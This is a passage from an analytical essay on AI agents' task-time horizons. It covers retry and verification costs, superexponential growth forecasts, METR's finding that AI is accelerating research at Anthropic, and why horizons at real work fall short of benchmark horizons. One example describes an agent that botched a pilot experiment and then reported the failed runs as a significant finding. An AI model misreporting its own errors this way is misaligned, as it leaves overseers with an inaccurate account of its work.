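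At that rate, even the cost of o3, which Ord puts at almost three times the human wage, would fall to that wage within six to eight months. The delay would grow if each new model started out at a higher multiple of the human wage. Prices may also fall more slowly in future. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so price drops measured on benchmarks may overstate how much cheaper an ability has become.

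### Paying for failed attempts

An agent at its 50% horizon fails half the time, and failed attempts also cost money. Suppose the user can spot a failure for free and retries until an attempt succeeds, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Let *N* be the expected number of attempts. The user makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, it fails and they expect to need *N* more. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. The expected cost per success is therefore the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses this measure to compare models.

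The table combines this formula with two of the survival curves discussed earlier, constant hazard and a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6. It assumes each attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge for the same task.

| Task length (multiples of the 50% horizon) | Attempts per success: constant hazard | Attempts per success: Weibull | Share of human cost: constant hazard | Share of human cost: Weibull |
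|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 4% | 5% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 8 | 3.8 | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 32 | 6.2 | 96% | 19% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 3,072% | 47% |

If checking costs nothing, the agent is cheaper than a person on tasks up to about 5 times its horizon under constant hazard, and up to about 15 times under the Weibull. Under constant hazard, halving the price of an attempt buys twice as many attempts for the same money, which extends this range by only one horizon.

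Checking is almost free in some fields, such as formal mathematics, where a program can verify a proof. *h1*, a 2026 paper on automated theorem proving (not the training study of the same name), gives an example in which extra attempts save money. Each attempt has an 80% chance of finding a proof for $1, a 10% chance of finding one for $100, and a 10% chance of failing after spending $100. Running one attempt at a time costs about $23 per proof, counting failures. Running two at once and stopping both at the first proof costs about $10, because a quick success by one usually stops the other before it spends $100.

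### The cost of checking

Most work needs a person to check the result. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, adds a reviewer's time to the cost of every attempt, allowing 20 seconds per image at $50 an hour, or about 28 cents an image. In general, if an attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *v*, and it succeeds with probability *p*, the cost per success is (*c* + *v*)/*p*, because failed attempts have to be checked too.

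The next table keeps the agent's own cost at 3% of the human cost and varies the cost of checking.

| Checking each attempt, as a share of human cost | Task at the 50% horizon | Three times the horizon: constant hazard | Three times the horizon: Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 6% | 24% | 11% |
| 10% | 26% | 104% | 50% |
| 20% | 46% | 184% | 88% |
| 30% | 66% | 264% | 126% |

When checking costs 20%, halving the price of computation lowers the total by less than 7%. Even if computation were free, the agent would be worthwhile only if it succeeded more than one time in five. Reaching that success rate on a 40-hour task requires a 50% horizon of about 17 hours under constant hazard, or about 10 under the Weibull. A longer horizon or a quicker way to check results would save this user far more than cheaper computation.

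These calculations assume that the checker never makes a mistake. Suppose it accepts every correct result but also accepts 10% of wrong ones. At three times the horizon under constant hazard, one attempt in eight would be correct, and 41% of accepted results would be wrong. Under the Weibull, 22% would be wrong. Retrying until a result passes gives the agent more chances to produce an error that the checker misses.

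### Tasks that retries cannot finish

If an agent can never do a task, *p* is zero and the cost per success is infinite. An average success rate doesn't show how many tasks are like this. METR, for example, found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of tasks, sometimes solved another third, and never solved the rest. The table follows 2,400 tasks split evenly among these groups, assuming that every failure is retried and that each attempt at a task in the middle group has a 50% chance of success.

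| Round | Attempts | New successes | Attempts per new success | Average attempts per success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 200 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 900 | 50 | 18 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 850 | 25 | 34 | 4.0 |

The simple formula predicts two attempts per success in every round. By the fifth round, the average has only doubled, but each new success takes 34 attempts, nearly all of them spent on tasks the agent cannot do. *The Retry Tax* (2026) distinguishes average from marginal cost because a user needs to know the marginal cost before allowing another retry. In this example, if checking costs 20% of the human cost and an attempt costs 3%, a second round costs 138% of the human cost per new success, so it is cheaper to hand the failures to a person after one try.

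The same problem affects the Weibull column in the retry table. Its curve may be gentler only because it averages over easy and hard tasks. Take the earlier example of an agent with a 5% chance of failing per hour on half its tasks and a 50% chance on the other half. It completes 40% of five-hour tasks, but finishing them all takes an average of nearly 17 attempts per task, not the 2.5 that a 40% success rate suggests, because the easy ones take 1.3 attempts on average and the hard ones 32. "About four attempts" at three times the horizon is therefore optimistic unless tasks of the same length are equally hard for the agent.

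### Training and running compute together

The 2.8-fold increase in horizon for each tenfold increase in compute, estimated from Llama and Qwen models, counts only training compute. Suppose a developer splits its compute equally between training a model and running it, then trains the next model with ten times as much. The amount of work its agents do, measured in human hours, stays the same.

| Change in running compute per hour of work | Change in total compute | Horizon multiple per tenfold of total compute |
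|---|---|---|
| None | × 5.5 | 4.0 |
| × 10 | × 10 | 2.8 |
| × 30 | × 20 | 2.2 |

Counting the compute used to run agents lowers the return only if that compute, per hour of work, grows faster than training compute. On METR's tasks, the cost of running agents has stayed at 3% of the human cost, which suggests that running compute hasn't grown faster, although the compute behind that 3% has probably increased because a dollar buys more computation each year. For returns to total compute to accelerate, each tenfold increase in compute would still have to multiply task length by more than the previous one did.

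The switch to reasoning models can add little to training compute but a lot to total compute. In the example given earlier, ten times as much reinforcement learning raised training compute by only 9%. If the model then reasoned 30 times as long on every task, total compute would rise more than fifteenfold. The increase would be smaller if users saved the long reasoning for tasks that needed it.

Developers can also trade training compute for inference compute. Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI doubts this figure because the charts had few points and no numbers on their compute axes, and because better training methods have probably improved the ratio since. Extra training can be worthwhile even at a poor ratio, since a developer trains a model once and runs it many times.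 An extra $100 million of training that cut the cost of a task from $10 to $5 would pay for itself after 20 million tasks.

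## Whether growth will keep speeding up

The best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, according to Kinniment and colleagues. If the doubling time stays at about 3.6 months, horizons will reach a working month (167 hours) about nine and a half months later. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, that would take about a year and a half.

Growth in task length could also keep speeding up, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. This might happen because long tasks get easier to master once an agent can do fairly long ones, or because AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Only the first cause would mean rising returns to compute. Faster research makes effective compute grow faster, but each tenfold increase in effective compute could still multiply task length by the same amount.

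### An agent with no finite horizon

An AI that could do any task a skilled person can do, however long the person would need, would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time, so if such an AI is ever built, horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. Kwa, in METR's January 2026 note, calls this a good argument that growth will eventually become superexponential.

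The argument doesn't establish when the doubling time will change, and the change might make little practical difference. Task length would have to double about 11.5 times to go from 27 hours to 80,000, roughly the number of working hours in a forty-year career. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about three and a half years.

The argument also depends on the success rate. People fail more often on longer tasks too, and the people METR timed had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. An AI that matched them would have the same finite horizon. An AI with an infinite 50% horizon would have to complete at least half the tasks of every length, which may be more than people can do.

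Error recovery is one way an agent's horizon might become unlimited. In Redwood Research's post on easily checked software tasks, Ryan Greenblatt argues that this happens if the agent can keep noticing and repairing its mistakes. Under the recovery formula, the horizon is inversely proportional to the share of errors left unrepaired. As the share repaired rises from zero to 80% in steps of 20 percentage points, the horizon grows by factors of 1.25, 1.33, 1.5 and 2. The last step, to 100%, makes it infinite, but irreversible errors would keep it finite.

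Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), an updated version of the original horizon study, examines a sample of failed runs. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its 31 runs, and o1 did so in 2 of its 32. The samples are small, and o1 gave up too early in half of its runs.

Greenblatt thought horizon growth on easily checked software tasks was already well into its superexponential phase. In early 2026, Cotra noted on her blog Planned Obsolescence that agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months, although the best horizon on METR's tasks was then about 12 hours. Horizons could therefore become practically unlimited where tests reveal every mistake but stay finite in other work.

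### Fewer new skills for each doubling

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems surpass the best human programmers in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which sets out the forecasts behind that date, argues that going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less progress than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. A two-month project needs much the same skills as a one-month project, such as planning, keeping records and noticing when a plan has failed, so an agent that has those skills needs to learn little more.

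Lifland and Jurkovic based this argument partly on human experience and were unsure whether that experience would carry over to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. The argument resembles the version of the hardest-subtask model in which difficulty has an upper limit. It fails if longer tasks keep including parts that are harder than any in shorter tasks.

Cotra expected growth to speed up for a related reason, her idea that long projects may be collections of shorter ones. She wrote in February 2026 that horizons measured in one person's working time should start to grow superexponentially "about now", and guessed that they would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months would have taken about three doublings of 3.3 months each, so even steady growth at the recent pace would nearly have been enough. METR's figure of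 27 hours in November is far below her guess. The comparison is imperfect because the new tasks were harder, but there is no sign of the acceleration she expected.

### Cutting each doubling time by a fixed fraction

Forecasters usually represent superexponential growth by making each doubling take a fixed fraction *f* less time than the last. If the first doubling takes *d* months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

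*d* + *d*(1 − *f*) + *d*(1 − *f*)² + … = *d* / *f*

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. These times add up to 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, after which the horizon would be infinite.

The table starts from a one-hour horizon and a first doubling of 4 months.

| Change in each doubling time | Months to 32 hours | Months to 1,024 hours | Months to an infinite horizon |
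|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 24 | 64 | never |
| None | 20 | 40 | never |
| 5% shorter | 18 | 32 | 80 |
| 10% shorter | 16 | 26 | 40 |
| 20% shorter | 13 | 18 | 20 |

Raising the cut from 5% to 10% makes the horizon become infinite more than three years earlier, but it changes the time needed to reach 32 hours by less than two months. A forecaster who has seen five doublings would struggle to tell the two cuts apart because each horizon estimate is so imprecise.

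The infinite horizon shouldn't be taken literally. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the thirtieth would take less than six days, and developers can't train and release a new AI model that fast. The growth model is more useful for estimating when horizons will reach some long but finite length.

METR's early data fitted an exponential much better than a hyperbola. In the simplest hyperbola, the horizon is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve reaches infinity, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The poor fit is therefore only weak evidence against a milder speed-up, such as each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. The original study also had only twelve frontier models, so a more flexible curve could easily have fitted the noise.

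Later measurements are a better test. From GPT-2's 2 seconds in 2019 to o3's 110 minutes in 2025, the horizon doubled about 11.7 times in just over six years. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the first would have taken about ten and a half months and the final one about three and a half. Those times look plausible, but continuing the same curve would have put horizons above 1,000 hours by November 2026. METR measured 27 hours, and differences between its task suites are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Doubling times may shrink by less than 10% each time, or may start shrinking only at longer horizons.

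Kwa warns that the little data available barely constrains this parameter. He notes that changing it in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

### The AI 2027 forecast and what followed

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Before counting any help from AI in research, Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% chance each, while Jurkovic gave exponential growth 50% and superexponential growth 40%. Both gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

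Lifland and Jurkovic also had to estimate how long a time horizon a "superhuman coder" needs. Lifland's median estimate was ten years of work on tasks like METR's, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. The dates below use these medians but leave out their other adjustments, such as the one for the time needed to make the agents cheaper and faster.

| | Doubling time stays at 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
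|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in November 2026 | 5.4 hours | 12 hours |
| Reaches 1.5 months of work (250 hours) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Reaches 10 years of work (20,000 hours) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

METR's 27-hour figure is a 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, it is a little over 5 hours, which is close to the exponential forecast and less than half the superexponential one.

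That doesn't rule out shrinking doubling times. If the first doubling had taken just over five months instead of 4.5, and each later doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would also have reached 5.4 hours by November 2026. The next doubling would then take about 3.4 months, and the horizon would become infinite in the second half of 2029. With a constant doubling time, the horizon wouldn't reach ten years of work until 2031.

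The forecasters revised their dates several times, in both directions. In May 2025 Lifland moved his horizon model's median from 2027 to 2029. He and his colleagues later found a coding error that had exaggerated how much AI would help research before the forecast milestone and had shifted a median by about nine months. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a system so capable that a company with it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

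By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were relying less on horizons. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people strongly disagreed about how superexponential the trend should be. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

Kokotajlo, for example, estimated that AI already made coding 2 times as fast, and that an automated coder would make it 20 times as fast. He also estimated that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubled every five months. Rising from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. A 20-fold speed-up is easier to define as an endpoint than an infinite horizon, but the present speed-up is hard to measure. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR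 thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

The same update judged that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

### AI speeding up AI research

If better AI speeds up research, horizons can grow superexponentially even when no task gets easier to learn. Suppose every doubling of the horizon makes research 11% faster. The next doubling then takes 10% less time, as in the table above, so we can't tell from a chart of horizons which mechanism is at work. Both can also operate at once. If each cuts the doubling time by 10% with every doubling, the combined cut is 19%, and a horizon that first doubles in 4 months becomes infinite after 21 months, instead of 40 with only one mechanism.

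The best evidence on whether growth will keep speeding up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigators spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff. They estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

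The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

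Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR guessed AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and concluded that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also concluded that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might still be unsure.

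The speed-up is hard to see in the horizons of public models. In November 2026 those horizons were doubling about as fast as they had been since 2024. This may be partly because companies hold back their strongest models. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos, and that including its unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

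### How far the feedback could go

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output, because researchers improve only the algorithms, which are one part of effective compute (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Suppose that each year training compute grows 4.5-fold and better algorithms add a sixfold gain. To double the overall growth rate with compute growth unchanged, algorithms would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast.

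Research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve 2.8 times as fast takes about 8 times the labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, which she then raises to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

Cotra takes this as a sign that AI is already contributing a great deal and could soon contribute far more. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But by the same arithmetic, four times the historical pace would take more than 40 times the original labour, not counting the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find. Since the human workforce grows no faster than before, AI's contribution must keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

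Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the result as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up without faster compute growth rules out the view that experiments already limit everything, but they could still become a limit later. Davidson is unsure whether progress will keep accelerating, but expects full automation to make it two to three times faster even if it doesn't accelerate further.

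Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions how much of the speed-up came from AI. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that increase brings AI's share of the speed-up below half. For example, progress in this model becomes 2.1 times as fast if labour grows fourfold, or if labour grows 2.3-fold and research compute doubles. METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration doesn't rule out this explanation, because experiments use compute too. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's research compute grew without its internal figures.

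The AI Futures Project nevertheless changed its forecasts substantially. Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2^0.8 is about 1.74), which they say is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose model was the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

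Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median was February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match their estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May pushed that date back. The forecast is therefore sensitive to how fast AI's contribution has been growing, and METR's report was the largest influence on it. At the bottom of METR's range, the same conversion gives only a 1.2-fold speed-up.

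### What could slow growth

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a slowdown in compute growth would delay long task horizons by years. It would also weaken the research feedback, since experiments need chips. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows about 90-fold in three years. Even if a dollar bought four times as much computing power by then, spending would have to rise more than twentyfold. Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs suggests that the largest runs may matter less than this implies, but total research compute is probably harder to do without.

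Some recent gains may also be one-time, such as the delayed boost from reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist suspects Anthropic got. On the capability index, progress at both OpenAI and Anthropic looks roughly linear before and after each company's change of pace. This fits a single increase in speed better than a continuously shrinking doubling time, though the data are sparse.

Training on long tasks is another obstacle. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that agents work about five times as fast as people. At that speed, an agent finishes a one-hour task in 12 minutes but needs about 33 hours for a month-long one, so the same computers produce about 1/167 as many completed attempts to learn from. Someone also has to devise each month-long task and a reliable way to grade it.

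How much this matters depends on whether longer projects require new skills. If two-month projects need few skills that one-month projects don't, developers can train agents on the shorter ones and let the skills carry over, as Kim and colleagues found with puzzles and web navigation. But if longer projects keep requiring new skills, doubling times should start to lengthen once horizons pass the longest tasks that developers can train on.

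## Task horizons in real work

METR writes its tasks so that an agent can start with no background and a program can score the result. Few jobs consist of such tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that METR's own researchers listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. Programs score every task. Agents never have to work with or against anyone else, lose little by wasting time or money, rarely fail because of a single mistake, and work in an environment that hardly changes unless they change it.

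All five differences probably make the tasks easier than comparable office work. The 27-hour horizon METR measured in November 2026 could therefore correspond to a much shorter one at work. The most detailed data on the size of this gap come from AI companies, whose researchers now delegate much of their daily work to agents.

### Tasks delegated at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks the company's researchers give them. The table shows the share completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

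| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, not measured times. For an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably overstates the agents' success, because outcomes are hardest to determine in work that has no definite right answer. The November comparison used an updated method.

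In the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting those successes would more than double the agents' unaided success rate. The unaided rate is the fairer comparison with METR's results, because METR's agents also work without help. But METR's tasks come with the information an agent needs, whereas a researcher at OpenAI might intervene just to supply a fact that the agent had no way of knowing.

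Human help also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that works under a person's direction.

Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. Monitoring a training run can take a person hours but require few decisions, so the time it takes may be a poor measure of how hard it is.

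This variation makes the trend hard to interpret, because researchers have changed what they delegate. In January they mostly used agents for research and infrastructure code. By August they were also using them much more for technical help and monitoring. Suppose agents did only monitoring and serving code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grew from none of the tasks to 39% of them, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% without the agents improving at either.

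Changes in delegation can also hide progress, because people hand over harder work as they come to trust agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They found that the share of individual users who had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If tasks within each length band also got harder, the success rates understate how much agents improved. OpenAI's figures don't show which effect was larger.

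The agents fail at more than half of these tasks, but researchers still value them highly. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent in an OpenAI survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. An agent doesn't need a long horizon to be useful to someone who can quickly check and redirect it.

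### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

The writer Ramez Naam thinks these data contradict the well-known charts of AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons inferred from benchmarks with those for work inside OpenAI and Google. The Google data come from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, a published description of the model and its test results.

| Source of the benchmark or forecast horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's work horizon | Multiple of Google's work horizon |
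|---|---|---|
| Estimates for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Estimate for the best model on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The middle row implies work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also argues the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast.

The benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison are extrapolated to METR's scale from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For September, this method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. METR's own figure in November was almost the same, but for 50% success. The corresponding 80% horizon is probably about 5.4 hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's work horizon and 36 times Google's, fairly close to the multiples Naam found when he matched models. These figures are consistent with his claim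 that work horizons are tens of times shorter than benchmark horizons, but not with a gap of more than a hundredfold.

The work horizon at OpenAI also looks plausible. A logistic curve through the two October success rates, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% figure is rough because it lies far below the shorter band, but it is close to Naam's 12 minutes.

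At 50% success, the gap between this curve and METR's 27 hours is only about twelvefold. The gap may be larger at 80% partly because OpenAI's task lengths are rough estimates, and errors in task length flatten the success curve.

His claim about growth is harder to support. The next table shows curves fitted to OpenAI's figures for March and October, first with a separate slope for each month and then with one slope for both.

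| Fitted curves | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 51 to 133 minutes | 13 to 16 minutes |
| Shared slope | 37 to 150 minutes | 7 to 28 minutes |

With separate slopes, the 50% horizon doubles every five months and the 80% horizon doubles about every year and a half. With a shared slope, both double about every three and a half months, as fast as METR's trend. So the same four percentages can support or contradict Naam's conclusion. Success rates on shorter tasks would help determine the slope, but changes in delegation could still distort a trend measured over only seven months.

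### The index, Anthropic and impossible tasks

In an addendum, Naam responds to critics of his use of the capabilities index. The index covers mathematics as well as software, and models can be better at one than the other. Epoch AI's Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software version, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167.

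Converting from the general index could therefore overestimate Astra's horizon on software tasks, but probably not by much. Between GPT-4o and o3, scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose 22 points while the horizon grew 24-fold, or about five points per doubling. At that rate, the two-point difference between Astra's scores would change its horizon by about a third, so the choice of index is unlikely to explain a gap of 20-fold or more.

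Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in Naam's data. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. But "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. These estimates can't be converted into a task horizon, and because of Anthropic's redactions, METR's assessment doesn't settle whether the company is far ahead.

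A lead would have to be almost five doublings, or about 17 months at the recent pace, to close a 27-fold gap on its own. The public models show no such lead, since Fable 5.1 and Astra scored within three points of each other on both versions of the index. Anthropic's unreleased models could be further ahead.

Naam's critics also suggest that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't reach, or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. A benchmark designer would try to remove such tasks. The table shows what OpenAI's October figures would imply about the remaining tasks if a fixed share of the tasks in each band were impossible.

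| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but an 80% horizon of 44 minutes would still be about a seventh of the 5.4 hours that METR's result implies. The share of short tasks that are impossible probably isn't much higher than 20%, because if agents complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, at most a fifth of those can be impossible.

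Impossible tasks could also explain slow growth in the 80% horizon. If 15% of all tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its measured 80% horizon is then its 94% horizon on the possible tasks, and horizons at that level are much shorter and harder to estimate.

### Work that is hard to score

METR had found signs of a similar gap in its own research. In the original horizon study, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on sixteen features that make work messy, such as unclear goals, irreversible mistakes and changing surroundings. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

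Agents did worse on messier tasks, even after the researchers adjusted for task length. Each extra point on the messiness score lowered the success rate by roughly 8 percentage points. If that trend held at higher scores, the success rate on a task with a score of 9 would be almost 50 percentage points below that on an average task of the same length, but the suite had no tasks messy enough to test this. Agents improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half.

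METR also tested whether work that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. In 2025 it gave 18 real problems from open-source software projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR set up the software for each problem in advance and was confident that the agent could solve them without further context. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but people who reviewed the work as a whole found none of it ready to use. Some of it lacked adequate tests or documentation, and some was poorly written.

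The agent had often solved the central problem, so a person could have finished the job faster by building on its work than by starting again. But the agent had no complete successes, so the results give no 50% horizon. The model was also much weaker than current ones, and 18 problems are too few to estimate a low success rate precisely.

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgement, because AI research requires it too. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

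A score of zero doesn't show whether models are close to designing a useful test or far from it, so METR can't measure how fast they are improving at this task until they begin to succeed.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it.

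Work that scores 65% can be far from acceptable. If a task had ten independent requirements and an agent had a 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need a 93% chance of meeting each. Real requirements aren't independent or equally difficult, and Hong and colleagues note that the models may have met mostly the easier ones.

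Epoch tested six newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them, including the two that led Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard expected of an employee.

Epoch had dropped one task from its test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Staff now partly automate that work. Removing tasks that agents already do well keeps the test difficult, so its scores understate how much of Epoch's work agents can do.

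### How the gap could arise

One likely cause is missing feedback. In Epoch's October trial, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a programming task, a failing test might have exposed the mistake.

If an agent repairs 95% of its errors with tests but only 50% without them, removing the tests raises the share left unrepaired from 5% to 50%. By the recovery formula, this cuts the agent's horizon to a tenth of its length, even if it makes no more errors.

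Agents may also lack context. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. People who have worked somewhere for years know many standards and past decisions that nobody has written down.

Context also affects how long people take. People who knew METR's code solved problems in it 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did, and METR's horizons are based on people more like the contractors. If OpenAI's estimates instead reflect how long its own researchers would take, that difference alone could explain the twelvefold gap at 50% success. Agents might then be about as capable at work as on METR's tasks, and the horizons would differ only because task length was measured differently.

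Real work may also contain more parts that an agent can't do. A company's system for serving models, for example, is probably private and unusual, so agents have seen little like it in training. Under the hardest-subtask model, an agent that can do 99% of parts has a 50% horizon of 69 parts. If it can do only 90% of the parts in unfamiliar work, its horizon drops to about 7 parts.

Either missing context or parts that were too difficult for the agents could explain the interventions at OpenAI. Agents completed many of the longer tasks after a person stepped in, so they must have been able to do much of the work. Records of what people supplied would help distinguish the two causes. For example, a forgotten file path would suggest missing context, while a new program design would suggest that the agent couldn't do that part itself.

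### If the gap stays constant

If work horizons are always shorter than benchmark horizons by the same factor *c*, the doubling time stays the same, as it does with a constant error in human times. Work horizons only reach any given length later, by

delay = doubling time × log₂(*c*)

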